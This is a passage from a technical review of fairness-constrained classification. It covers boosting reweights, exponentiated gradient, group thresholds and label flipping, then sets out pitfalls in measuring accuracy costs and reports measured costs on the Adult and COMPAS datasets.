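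Developers can also constrain the weights on training examples while the model is learning. Boosting combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than chance. In AdaBoost, a standard version, each new weak classifier trains on weights that emphasize the examples the current model gets wrong. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) changes these weights as little as possible so that the positive examples of both groups have nearly the same total weight. The next weak classifier trains on the changed weights, but its vote in the final model depends on its error under the original weights.

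Asiaee and Aryan state that this constraint on the training weights doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. Each weak classifier still minimizes weighted error rather than equalizing error rates. The classifiers' votes have a separate set of weights, and the final prediction depends nonlinearly on the whole sequence of classifiers.

The slack in this method is a difference in total weight, so a slack of 0.25 doesn't correspond to any particular gap in predictions. On COMPAS, AdaBoost's own weights already met that limit, so the method changed nothing and the difference in true positive rates between Black and White defendants stayed at 18.8 points. On German credit, tightening the slack from 0.25 to 0.10 raised the average difference between men and women from 4.6 to 6.3 points, although that rise is well within the spread across the ten data splits.

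The paper also tries to predict the cost of the constraint. A weak classifier's edge is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half. Asiaee and Aryan prove that the edge under the original weights is lower than the edge under the changed weights by at most

δ = √(KL / 2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the changed weights are from the original ones. Their guarantee that training error will fall requires the edge to be larger than δ in every round. In the Adult run that they examine in detail, the edge averaged 0.133 and δ averaged 0.326, so the guarantee didn't apply. The real drop in the edge was tiny, from 0.133 to 0.131. However, boosting stopped after 10 rounds instead of 100, because the next weak classifier was no better than chance under the original weights. Much of the accuracy loss probably comes from this early stop.

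### Exponentiated gradient as a game

Agarwal and colleagues constrain the predictions themselves. Their method, exponentiated gradient, is a game between a learner, which chooses a classifier, and an opponent, which sets a multiplier on each constraint. A multiplier is the price of violating that constraint. The learner tries to minimize the following total, and the opponent tries to maximize it:

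error + sum over all constraints of [multiplier × (violation − slack)]

With two groups, demographic parity consists of four constraints, because each group's positive rate can't be too far above or below the overall rate. Equalized odds has eight, because the same limits apply separately to people with positive labels and people with negative labels.

1. All multipliers start out equal. The prices for being above and below the overall rate cancel out, so the first classifier is the unconstrained model.
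2. The learner trains a classifier in which every error costs 1 and every positive prediction carries an extra charge or discount. For demographic parity, the charge depends on the person's group, and for equalized odds, on the group and the recorded label.
3. The opponent measures the violations. Multipliers grow exponentially where the violation exceeds the slack and shrink where it doesn't, and their sum stays below a cap, B.
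4. The two players repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither could gain more than a small amount, ν, by departing from its average choice so far.
5. The result is a mixture of all the classifiers from step 2. For each new person, it picks one of them at random and uses its prediction.

The penalties on positive predictions, weighted by group size, add up to zero. On Adult, a penalty of 0.1 for men therefore means a penalty of about −0.21 for women. If p is the probability of a positive label, a positive prediction then has the lower expected loss for men with p above 0.55 and for women with p above 0.40. These match the cut-offs of the most accurate rule for demographic parity, so the game amounts to a search for the right penalty.

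In the example, the groups are equally large, so a penalty on positive predictions for group A comes with an equal reward for positive predictions for group B. If the penalty is below 0.2, the unconstrained classifier is still best. Above 0.2, the best classifier rejects the 20 people in group A at 0.6 and accepts the 30 in group B at 0.4. The shares of positive predictions become 30% and 50%, a gap of 20 points in the other direction. Using the first classifier 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time gives both groups a share of 38% and is 75% accurate. This mixture is as accurate as the best solution without randomness, but the outcome for those 50 people depends on chance.

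Agarwal and colleagues also describe a grid search, which tries many penalties and keeps a single deterministic classifier. In the example, it would probably leave a gap of 20 or 30 points, because only a penalty of exactly 0.2 allows parity without a mixture of classifiers.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method's error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most 2ν plus a sampling error. The violation can exceed the slack by up to (1 + 2ν)/B plus another sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups. If B is 100, the first term is about one percentage point. Raising B reduces it but may require many more rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier of its type in every round, which ordinary training algorithms only approximate. In practice, the result can be useless. When Asiaee and Aryan ran exponentiated gradient on German credit, it had an accuracy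 of 70.0% and no difference in true positive rates in any of the ten splits, the same as predicting good credit for everyone.

The slack limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between groups can be larger than the slack. On Adult, men make up about two thirds of the data, so the overall rate is closer to theirs, and a slack of 5 points allows a gap of 7.4 points between women and men. With two equally large groups, the permitted gap is twice the slack.

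*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to more than two classes and to several constraints at once. The result is still a randomized classifier.

### Group thresholds on scores

Most models compute a score before they make a decision. A developer can leave the score unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, using data from people whose labels and groups are known. For each group, the developer calculates the TPR and FPR at every cut-off and finds the convex region of attainable rates. The developer then uses a linear program to select one point in each region.

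Let s be a group's share of the data, b its base rate, and r the slack. For equalized odds, the program minimizes the overall error rate,

sum over both groups of s × [b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b) × FPR],

subject to

|TPR in group A − TPR in group B| ≤ r and |FPR in group A − FPR in group B| ≤ r.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* introduced this program because common software offered only exact equality. For demographic parity, the program replaces the two limits with a single limit on the difference in b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR. The program in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) can apply both constraints together.

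The developer then turns each point into a decision rule. A corner of the region needs one cut-off. A point on the edge between two corners needs two cut-offs, with a random decision for anyone who scores between them. Points inside the region need more randomness, as in the lender's case.

In the example, lowering group B's cut-off to just below 0.4 closes the gap and reduces accuracy to 75%, the highest possible with the gap closed. With real data, the scores only approximate the true probabilities. For each group and label, Hardt and colleagues compare the share of people whose model score is above each cut-off with the share whose true probability is above it. If the largest difference is d, the extra loss under equalized odds is at most 2√2 × d. This bound is loose, since a difference of 0.01 allows an extra loss of almost three percentage points.

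The other source of loss is the need for data to choose the cut-offs. In a small group, a cut-off that equalizes the rates in one sample may not do so in another. Using more data for this step leaves less for training. On COMPAS, Jiang and Dobriban used 30% of the data to train the model, 35% to choose the decision rules, and 35% for testing.

### Flipping hard labels

Hardt and colleagues also give a procedure for models that output only yes or no. It has four parameters, which are the probabilities of a final yes after an original yes and after an original no in each of the two groups. A linear program finds the values that satisfy the constraint with the smallest loss. The procedure can't distinguish people who narrowly missed a yes from people who were far from one, because both have the same original prediction.

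In the example, it can close the gap by rejecting a random 30 of the 50 people in group A with positive predictions. On average, 78% of the people it rejects have positive labels, so each reversal reduces the expected number of correct predictions by 0.56. Accuracy falls to 69.6%, a loss of 8.4 points instead of 3. Accepting a random 30 of the rejected people in group B would reduce accuracy slightly more.

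| Method | Remaining gap | Accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 30 points | 78% | none |
| Reweighing | 30 points | 78% | none |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0 | 75% | 3 points |
| Score thresholds | 0 | 75% | 3 points |
| Label flipping | 0 | 69.6% | 8.4 points |

Kamiran and Calders derive a general formula for demographic parity. If the flipped predictions are as reliable as the rest, the expected loss is

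(2 × accuracy − 1) × smaller group's share × reduction in the gap,

which here is 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 8.4 points. The loss is proportional to the reduction, so even the first points of the gap are expensive. With score thresholds, the first reversals affect the most uncertain people and lose very little. For Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained network on Adult, the formula gives a loss of 3.5 points for narrowing the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points. Their adversary achieved the same reduction with a loss of 0.9. Kamiran and Calders also compared the two procedures on Adult, under its other name, Census Income. With all three of the classifiers they tried, score thresholds did considerably better.

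Label flipping has the same disadvantage under equalized odds. On an ROC plot, it can reach only a four-sided region for each group, whose corners are rejecting everyone, accepting everyone, following the model, and doing the opposite of the model. Score thresholds can reach everything under the group's ROC curve, which usually lies above the straight sides of that region. If a model has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20% in one group, and the constraint requires an FPR of 10%, label flipping has to reject a random half of the accepted people, which also halves the TPR to 35%. A higher cut-off would reject the lowest-scoring half of the false positives and would normally keep the TPR well above 35%.

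Both procedures come from Hardt and colleagues, so a result for "Hardt's method" could refer to either. Chen and colleagues tested the AIF360 version, which changes output labels at random, while Agarwal and colleagues tested the version that uses scores. A large accuracy loss from changing labels at random is little evidence of how much accuracy score thresholds lose.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Retraining | Sensitive attribute at decision time | Randomized decisions | Direct limit on the gap |
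|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Once | Not needed | No | No |
| Fair representations | Once | Depends on the version | No | No |
| Exponentiated gradient | Many times | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Score thresholds | None | Needed | Sometimes | Yes |
| Label flipping | None | Needed | Yes | Yes |

The law may determine whether a model can use the sensitive attribute to make decisions. Kamiran and Calders mention a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers may no longer charge women less than men. They also find it contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions that should not depend on it, and they warn that doing so may amount to reverse discrimination. Sometimes the attribute is unknown when the decision is made.

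The argument for using the attribute is accuracy. Suppose a model in the example is given each person's probability but not their group. The most accurate way for it to reach exact parity is to accept everyone at 0.4, a random half of the people at 0.9, and nobody else. This is only 62% accurate, and it rejects people at 0.6 while accepting those at 0.4. The example is extreme, because real inputs usually reveal more about the group, but it shows why banning the attribute can greatly reduce accuracy and lead to strange decisions.

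Randomized decisions can achieve exact equality where fixed cut-offs can't, and they can improve accuracy at a given gap. But two people with identical records may get different outcomes, which is hard to justify to the one who was rejected. *Attainability and Optimality* also discusses the possible social harm. A developer who wants to avoid randomness can allow some gap between groups or require only equal opportunity. For demographic parity, separate cut-offs are enough if few people share the same score. Another option is to randomly change only a few predictions. Jiang and Dobriban changed around 6% of predictions on COMPAS to limit several gaps, including those for demographic parity and equalized odds, to about 5 points.

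A smaller slack gives stronger protection, while a larger one avoids the last reversals, which reduce accuracy the most. The size of the dataset limits how small a slack can be verified. A 30% test set from German credit contains only about 24 people aged 25 or under with bad credit, too few to verify a slack of one point in their false positive rate.

A company that can't retrain its model, for example because it bought it, has to change the predictions instead. Score thresholds are the better option if the model provides scores, and label flipping is for models that provide only decisions. Retraining has a theoretical advantage for equalized odds, because the learner can use all the inputs, while thresholds can use only the information in the score. *Attainability and Optimality* proves that the best classifier trained with the constraint is at least as accurate as the best one that post-processing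 can produce. The advantage shrinks as the score approaches the true probability. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, fitting exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as fitting the underlying model, whereas reweighing needs only one new training run.

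## How to compare a constrained with an unconstrained model

An accuracy cost is the difference in accuracy between a constrained and an unconstrained model, but the two models often differ in more than the fairness constraint. According to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 254 of 308 experiments compare a fairness method with the original model. Such a comparison isolates the effect of the constraint only if both models use the same learning algorithm, dataset and objective, and the difference in accuracy is larger than the noise.

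### Use the same base model

Suppose a paper adds a constraint to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but compares the result with unconstrained logistic regression. If boosting is two points more accurate on these data and the constraint lowers its accuracy by three points, the measured loss will be one point. If the paper instead compared constrained logistic regression with unconstrained boosting, and the constraint again lowered accuracy by three points, the measured loss would be five.

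A negative accuracy cost in a published table, meaning the constrained model was more accurate, is a warning sign. A constraint can't raise the highest possible accuracy, so either the difference is noise or a better unconstrained model exists. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy on US census data than unconstrained gradient boosting. Two possible reasons are that some of these methods use far more computing time and that a constraint can help a model generalize when the labels are noisy. Both models should get the same search over training settings to rule out computing time as the reason.

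The constrained and unconstrained models also need inputs prepared in the same way. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested a method that edits each input column until its values have the same distribution in every group, then trains an ordinary classifier on the edited data. Support vector machines were consistently more accurate when the sensitive attribute was encoded with two values instead of several, but most other classifiers showed no such difference. If the two models use different encodings, the measured difference in accuracy includes the effect of the encoding. The benchmark *FFB* (2023) attributes some of the disagreement between earlier papers to inconsistent preprocessing and data splits, and uses one procedure for all methods.

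### Use the same objective

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group thresholds from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn to eight prediction tasks. The unconstrained models used the default cut-off, while the constrained ones used thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy, so their objectives differ.

The change matters most when one class is rare. Let b be the base rate and p a person's probability of a positive label. A positive prediction raises the true positive rate in proportion to p / b and lowers the true negative rate in proportion to (1 − p) / (1 − b). Balanced accuracy improves when the first is larger, which happens when p is above b. The best cut-off for balanced accuracy is therefore the base rate, about 0.17 on MEPS, while the best cut-off for plain accuracy is 0.5. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.17 lowers plain accuracy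 even without a fairness constraint.

In Narla's results, the constraints lowered accuracy on MEPS by 7.1 to 13.3 points. The best unconstrained model was 85.9% accurate, so the constrained models were at most 78.8% accurate, below the 82.8% of a constant prediction. When a constrained model does worse than a constant prediction, the reader should check whether the objective changed.

A jump in positive predictions for every group is another sign. On consumer loans from Lending Club, one model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income quartile, although only 20% defaulted. Narla notes that separating the effect of the constraint from that of maximizing balanced accuracy would require an unconstrained model with the same objective.

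### Compare at the same slack

Most methods that act before or during training leave some gap between groups, while researchers usually set group thresholds to allow none. In the earlier lending example for equalized odds, a new method that stopped at a gap of 5 points would seem 2.5 points more accurate than group thresholds, even if it had no real advantage. This fault is easy to spot in a table that ranks methods by accuracy but lists a different remaining gap for each.

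A reader can sometimes compare methods reported at different fairness gaps by mixing a constrained model with the unconstrained one. Suppose the unconstrained model is 85% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and the constrained model is 81% accurate with a gap of 4 points. Using each model for a random half of people gives 83% accuracy and a gap of at most 12 points. A rival method with 82.5% accuracy and a gap of 12 points is therefore worse than this mixture, even though it is more accurate than the constrained model.

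Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, criticized Friedler and colleagues for comparing methods at single points and ignoring the choice of cut-off. They compared 28 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods using a single score:

fair efficiency = 2 × P × F / (P + F)

P is predictive performance and F is fairness, both averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1 and every strength of the constraint. The score therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of one setting. But it also includes cut-offs near 0 and 1, where a model looks fair because it gives almost everyone the same prediction. For someone who must meet a specific limit on the gap, accuracy at that limit is more useful.

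### Unprocessing and the test of 11,000 models

Hardt co-invented group thresholds for equalized odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on them. At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Cruz and Hardt argued that unequal base models and unequal slack had distorted the comparisons behind those claims. Their linear program for group thresholds, described earlier, deals with the slack. To deal with the base models, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes the scores of any trained model and chooses the group cut-offs that minimize its error, with no limit on the gap. Applied to a constrained model, this recovers an unconstrained version of it.

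Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and model B, trained under a constraint, is 79% accurate with a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 80%, A probably has the better scores, and applying group-specific thresholds to them should give at least 79% accuracy at a gap of 5 points.

The experiment covered 20 combinations of algorithms. Four were standard ones: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The others added one of five fairness methods, including learned fair representations and exponentiated gradient. Each combination ran with 50 random choices of training settings, which gave 1,000 models per test. There were 11 tests on six datasets, hence 11,000 models. Five of the datasets come from the American Community Survey and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. For each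 of these, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on a 20% validation set and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. On the same validation set, fit group thresholds to that one model for each level of slack, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

The most accurate model, with thresholds applied, matched or beat every other model at every equalized odds gap, within 95% confidence intervals. This was also true on MEPS, although the intervals there were the widest of any dataset.

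In the main census tests, the selected model was always a form of gradient boosting. In three of those five tests, Cruz and Hardt had trained it with a fairness method and then unprocessed it. Fairness methods can therefore still be useful during training, since they sometimes produce better scores. The result suggests that a developer can look for the best scores first and choose the slack afterwards.

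Theory supports this when the scores are close to the true probabilities, but it allows exceptions. Woodworth and colleagues published counterexamples in 2017 for particular loss functions and predictors, and a small example shows how thresholds can fail. Half of all people have a positive label. Membership in one of two groups matches the label 90% of the time, and one other input matches it 80% of the time. Among people with the same label, the group and the other input are independent. The most accurate yes-or-no rule uses only the group and is right for 90% of people. Because this rule gives everyone in a group the same decision, changing its decisions can satisfy equalized odds only at 50% accuracy. A rule that follows the other input satisfies it at 80%. If the model outputs probabilities, its scores vary within each group, and group thresholds can recover the 80% rule. Cruz and Hardt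 found no such failure in their data, perhaps because gradient boosting estimates probabilities well on large tables.

The study's evidence is less direct for the datasets that most papers use. It replaced Adult with a larger, modern income dataset. It left out COMPAS because of measurement bias and label leakage, which means that the inputs contain information about the outcome that wouldn't be available for a real prediction, and German credit because it is small and old and doesn't reliably record sex. These are good reasons to avoid the datasets, but the study doesn't show whether the result holds on small datasets, where scores are probably further from the true probabilities. It also tested only equalized odds, not demographic parity.

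### Fit thresholds on held-out data

A random forest can fit its training data almost perfectly. Its scores for the people in that data are then close to 0 or 1, while its scores for new people are much less certain. Thresholds that equalize the groups on the training data may therefore fail to equalize them on new data.

Narla first fitted thresholds on the training data, as the examples in Fairlearn's documentation do. With random forests, the demographic parity gap grew on both MEPS and a small dataset of school students. When Narla instead fitted the thresholds on a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap shrank on both. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which fit the training data less closely, the held-out thresholds reduced the gap by less than the original thresholds did.

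Very small groups cause a similar problem. Narla's COMPAS test set has six racial groups, one with only seven Asian defendants and another with a single Native American defendant. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so a group this small can determine it. The table compares the first measurements with two checks.

| Dataset and model | Parity gap before and after, first measurement | Check | Parity gap before and after, with the check |
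|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | Groups of at least 30 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | Groups of at least 30 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | Groups of at least 30 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| MEPS, random forest | 0.089 → 0.253 | Held-out thresholds | 0.086 → 0.037 |
| Students, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | Held-out thresholds | 0.235 → 0.007 |

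The COMPAS values 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857 are 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7, so they depend on the predictions for seven people. Gaps that are simple fractions, or identical for two different models, suggest a tiny group. A gap that grows after the constraint is applied suggests that the thresholds were fitted on the wrong data, especially with a random forest. Across all eight tasks, 14 combinations of model and dataset started with a parity gap above 20 points. The constraint appeared to widen the gap in five of them, and each of those five results reversed under one of the two checks.

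### Repeat the split

Friedler and colleagues ran every algorithm on the same ten random splits, training on two thirds of the data each time, and found surprisingly large differences in the fairness measures from split to split. No algorithm was consistently best. A table that doesn't report the spread across splits can't show whether its ranking would hold on another split.

Noise also makes a fair model look unfair, because papers usually report the gap without its sign. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 70% of each age group in the population behind German credit. With about 57 younger and 243 older people in a 30% test set, the measured gap would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points by chance alone, and its average absolute value would be about five points. Averaging the signed gaps over many splits and taking the absolute value only at the end avoids most of this error.

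Chen and colleagues repeated each run 50 times and used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of results by rank, to decide whether accuracy had changed. But the 50 splits of a dataset reuse the same people, so a small p-value shows that a difference is stable under reshuffling without showing that it would appear in a new sample. Using the same splits for both models and subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's within each split removes much of the noise they share.

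Even when the average results are stable, the predictions for individual people may not be. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and measured how often two of them agree about a person. If B₀ models predict negative and B₁ positive, with B models in total, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)].

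The value is 1 if all models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases were below 0.7, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly. For nearly a quarter, the value was about 0.5, so the prediction depended on which model the researcher kept. Predictions on Adult were more stable, but they were more arbitrary for men than for women.

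Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. On most datasets, the gaps in error rates were small after this step, without any fairness constraint. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between White and non-White defendants was between 1.8 and 3 points, depending on the version. Adult was an exception, where the gap in false negative rates between men and women with random forests fell from 6.3 points to 4.1 in one version and 5.8 in the other.

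They conclude that much of the unfairness in published baselines comes from looking at only a few models, and that experiments relying on cross-validation should be re-examined. This is a strong argument for averaging, but weaker evidence that the gaps aren't real, because the abstaining models are scored only on the people they classify. With random forests on COMPAS, the simple version would skip almost half of the test cases, and those people still need a decision.

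*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) adds the objection that random test sets share the training set's biases. It instead selects test data by propensity score, the estimated probability that a person belongs to a group given their other characteristics. Matching people this way can help separate the effect of group membership from other differences. But it also changes the population, so the result is no longer the demographic parity gap among everyone the model would classify.

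### Put intervals on accuracy and on the gap

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, evaluated one COMPAS model on two test sets and got two different accuracy-disparity frontiers. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, the disparity was visibly larger on one test set than on the other. If the two curves had been labeled as different methods, a reader would have concluded that one method was better.

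Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious interval for accuracy. With n test cases and a permitted error probability α, the true accuracy is within

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − α. At 95% confidence, that is 2.0 points for a tenth of Adult, 5.5 for a tenth of COMPAS, and 7.8 for 300 people from German credit. The usual normal approximation gives narrower intervals, about 3.7 points on COMPAS for a model with 67% accuracy. The interval for the gap is often wider still, because it depends on the smaller group. To get an interval for the accuracy cost itself, a researcher can resample the test set many times and recalculate both models' accuracy on each resample. This takes into account that the two models make the same prediction for most people.

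Intervals for the whole frontier are harder to construct. Taufiq and colleagues train one neural network that takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an extra input, so changing this input traces the whole frontier. If the network's accuracy is at least L and its gap is at most U, with 97.5% confidence for each, then the smallest possible gap at accuracy L is at most U, with 95% confidence. The lower bound is less certain, because a better model that nobody has trained might exist. They estimate how much smaller its gap could be by training two further models separately.

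They then counted how often existing methods did clearly worse than the intervals allow on Adult, COMPAS, an image dataset and a text dataset. The share was 45% for adversarial training, 35% for a post-processing method, 21% for exponentiated gradient, and 3% for a method based on kernel density estimates. The 35% figure doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the post-processing method isn't their linear program and the figure includes the image and text datasets. Computing the intervals requires data that the network hasn't trained on, so they may be too wide to be useful on a dataset as small as German credit.

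### The Fairea baseline

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a minimum standard for fairness methods. It replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the majority class, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and plots the accuracy and gap at each step. At 100%, the model predicts the same class for everyone, so the gap is zero.

Let m be the share of replaced predictions. On average,

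accuracy = (1 − m) × original accuracy + m × majority share

gap = (1 − m) × original gap.

The baseline is therefore a straight line from the original model to the constant prediction. The same formula holds for the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap. A method that reduces the gap and loses accuracy has a "good" trade-off if it lies above the line and a "poor" one if it lies below. Fairea has three more categories, for methods that improve both accuracy and fairness, worsen both, or raise accuracy while widening the gap. Hort and colleagues evaluated 12 methods and found that 15% of cases fell below the baseline and another 34% worsened both accuracy and fairness.

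Failing the Fairea test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence for it, because the Fairea baseline loses so much accuracy. To narrow the gap of Zhao and Gordon's network on Adult from 18.9 to 3.2 points, Fairea has to replace 83% of the predictions, which lowers accuracy by 7.6 points. A method that lost 6 points would therefore count as a good trade-off, even though random label flipping would lose less than half as much as Fairea and Zhao and Gordon's adversarial training lost only 0.9 points.

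How hard the baseline is to beat also depends on the data. With Narla's most accurate unconstrained models, using this method to close the gap completely would lower accuracy by about 3 points on MEPS but 14 on COMPAS, because a constant prediction is much more accurate on MEPS. The code repository, maxhort's *Fairea*, also includes versions that replace predictions with random labels or with a single fixed class. The majority class is the strictest of these baselines because it loses the least accuracy.

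The Fairea baseline doesn't work for every performance measure. Chen and colleagues point out that recall on the majority class rises as Fairea replaces more predictions, so there is no trade-off to plot. They use the baseline only with measures that cover both classes, and average over 50 training runs with 50 random replacements at each step.

### Checklist

- Use the same algorithm, input columns, rows and search over settings for both models.
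- Optimize both for the same measure, and report the accuracy of a constant prediction.
- Compare accuracy at the same remaining gap, preferably at several gaps.
- Include group thresholds on the most accurate model as a competitor, if the law allows them.
- Fit thresholds on data that neither training nor testing uses.
- State the size of every group in the test set, and of each label within it for equalized odds.
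- Repeat the split at least ten times, with the same splits for every method.
- Give intervals for the accuracy cost and for the remaining gap.

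## Measured costs on Adult and COMPAS

In four recent studies, enforcing a single constraint on Adult or COMPAS lowered accuracy by between almost zero and about nine percentage points. Even for the same constraint and dataset, the loss can be about one point in one study and more than four in another. Most of this variation comes from differences in the methods, the remaining fairness gaps and the base models.

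*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) corrects the predictions of logistic regression, a random forest, and XGBoost, an implementation of gradient boosting. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) applies group thresholds to XGBoost while keeping the total number of positive predictions fixed. Asiaee and Aryan report results for their boosting method and two older ones. Jiang and Dobriban test several post-processing methods on COMPAS and on a modern replacement for Adult. The sensitive attribute is sex for Adult and race for COMPAS throughout.

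### Adult

All gaps in the table are in percentage points. Arévalo and Oliva describe their error-rate measure as an average of absolute differences, but many of their values are negative, so it must be the less reliable signed average. They don't state the number of splits, but their confidence intervals imply about 100. Asiaee and Aryan's table gives only the difference in true positive rates (TPR).

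| Study | Base model | Method | Constraint | Accuracy | Gap | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arévalo and Oliva | Logistic regression | Equalized-odds post-processing | Equalized odds | 84.6% → 81.9% | Signed average: 9.6 → 0.2 | About 100 |
| Arévalo and Oliva | Random forest | Equalized-odds post-processing | Equalized odds | 84.1% → 81.4% | Signed average: 8.5 → 0.3 | About 100 |
| Arévalo and Oliva | XGBoost | Equalized-odds post-processing | Equalized odds | 86.9% → 84.4% | Signed average: 7.3 → 0.2 | About 100 |
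| Arévalo and Oliva | Logistic regression | Reject option | Probably parity | 84.6% → 78.4% | Parity: 18.7 → 4.6 | About 100 |
| Arévalo and Oliva | Logistic regression | Counterfactual averaging | None directly | 84.6% → 84.3% | Parity: 18.7 → 11.6 | About 100 |
| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost | Reweighing | None directly | 85.4% → 85.3% | TPR: 18.5 → 11.5 | 10 |
| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost | Projected boosting, slack 0.25 | Equal opportunity, on training weights | 85.4% → 81.1% | TPR: 18.5 → 4.3 | 10 |
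| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost | Projected boosting, slack 0.10 | Equal opportunity, on training weights | 85.4% → 80.4% | TPR: 18.5 → 2.9 | 10 |
| Asiaee and Aryan | AdaBoost as baseline | Exponentiated gradient | Equal opportunity | 85.4% → 76.1% | TPR: 18.5 → 0 | 10 |
| Goethals and colleagues | XGBoost | Group thresholds | Demographic parity | 1.1 points lost on average | Not reported → about 0 | 1 |
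| Goethals and colleagues | XGBoost | Group thresholds | Equal opportunity | 0.5 points lost on average | Not reported → about 0 | 1 |

Equalized-odds post-processing lowers accuracy by 2.8 points with logistic regression, 2.7 with the random forest and 2.5 with XGBoost. XGBoost with post-processing is only 0.3 points less accurate than logistic regression without it, so a developer who switched from logistic regression to XGBoost while adding the constraint could understate the accuracy lost to the constraint.

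Counterfactual averaging, which Arévalo and Oliva propose, loses very little accuracy. It computes two scores for each person, one with the recorded sex and one with the other sex, and averages them. This removes the direct influence of the sex column but not that of correlated columns such as marital status. The parity gap falls by seven points with logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 points with the random forest and from 18.5 to 16.5 with XGBoost.

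Arévalo and Oliva also state that the remaining equalized odds gap is at most half the average change in score when the sex column is switched. This can't hold in general, because the bound is zero for a model that ignores the sex column, and such a model can still have different error rates for men and women.

Averaging raised the random forest's accuracy by 0.4 points, to 84.5%. The rise is larger than the confidence intervals would explain, so the original forest was not the best model available. XGBoost was also more accurate, by more than two points.

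The reject option acts on people whose scores are close to the cut-off, giving the favourable outcome to those in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the rest. With logistic regression it loses 6.3 points on Adult. A perfect predictor would lose about the same under parity, 6.4 points, but the match is probably a coincidence. AIF360's version of the method picks the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy. If Arévalo and Oliva used that version, much of the loss on Adult may come from the change of objective rather than from the constraint. On COMPAS, where the two classes are nearly equal in size, the reject option loses only 1.2 points.

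Asiaee and Aryan's boosting method loses 4.3 points of accuracy with a slack of 0.25 and 5.0 points with a slack of 0.10. Reweighing closes seven points of the same gap and loses only 0.1 points of accuracy. Some of the difference is expected, because closing the last points of a gap loses the most accuracy. But the boosting method also loses accuracy by stopping early. At a slack of 0.10 it stops after about five rounds, and a model of five one-split trees is less accurate than one of a hundred. At a slack of 0.40, the constraint changes nothing, so the model trains for all 100 rounds and keeps its 85.4% accuracy. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the constraint tightens, since it is 80.0% at a slack of 0.15, slightly lower than at 0.10.

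The exponentiated gradient row shows 76.1% accuracy with no spread between splits, and a gap of exactly zero. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would get the same result, so this row is not evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by satisfying equal opportunity.

Jiang and Dobriban's results on ACSIncome suggest what a good method can achieve on this kind of task. ACSIncome has the same $50,000 threshold as Adult but uses 2018 survey data on 1.66 million people. Jiang and Dobriban apply a linear post-processing method by Xian and Zhao, which adjusts each group's cut-off, to a small neural network. With groups defined by sex and a slack of 0.05, accuracy falls from 79% to 78% under either constraint. The parity constraint narrows the parity gap from 17 to 5 points. The equalized odds constraint narrows the gap in TPR from 14 to 3 points and the gap in false positive rates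 (FPR) from 8 to 3.

### How the cost depends on the share of people selected

Many decision-makers have a fixed number of people to select, such as a university with a set number of places or a clinic with a set number of appointments. Goethals and colleagues therefore compare an uncorrected and a corrected model that give positive predictions to the same share of people. For demographic parity, the corrected model selects the same share of each group, starting with the highest scores. For equal opportunity, it uses cut-offs that equalize the TPR across groups. They repeat the comparison for every share from 1% to 100% and average the losses.

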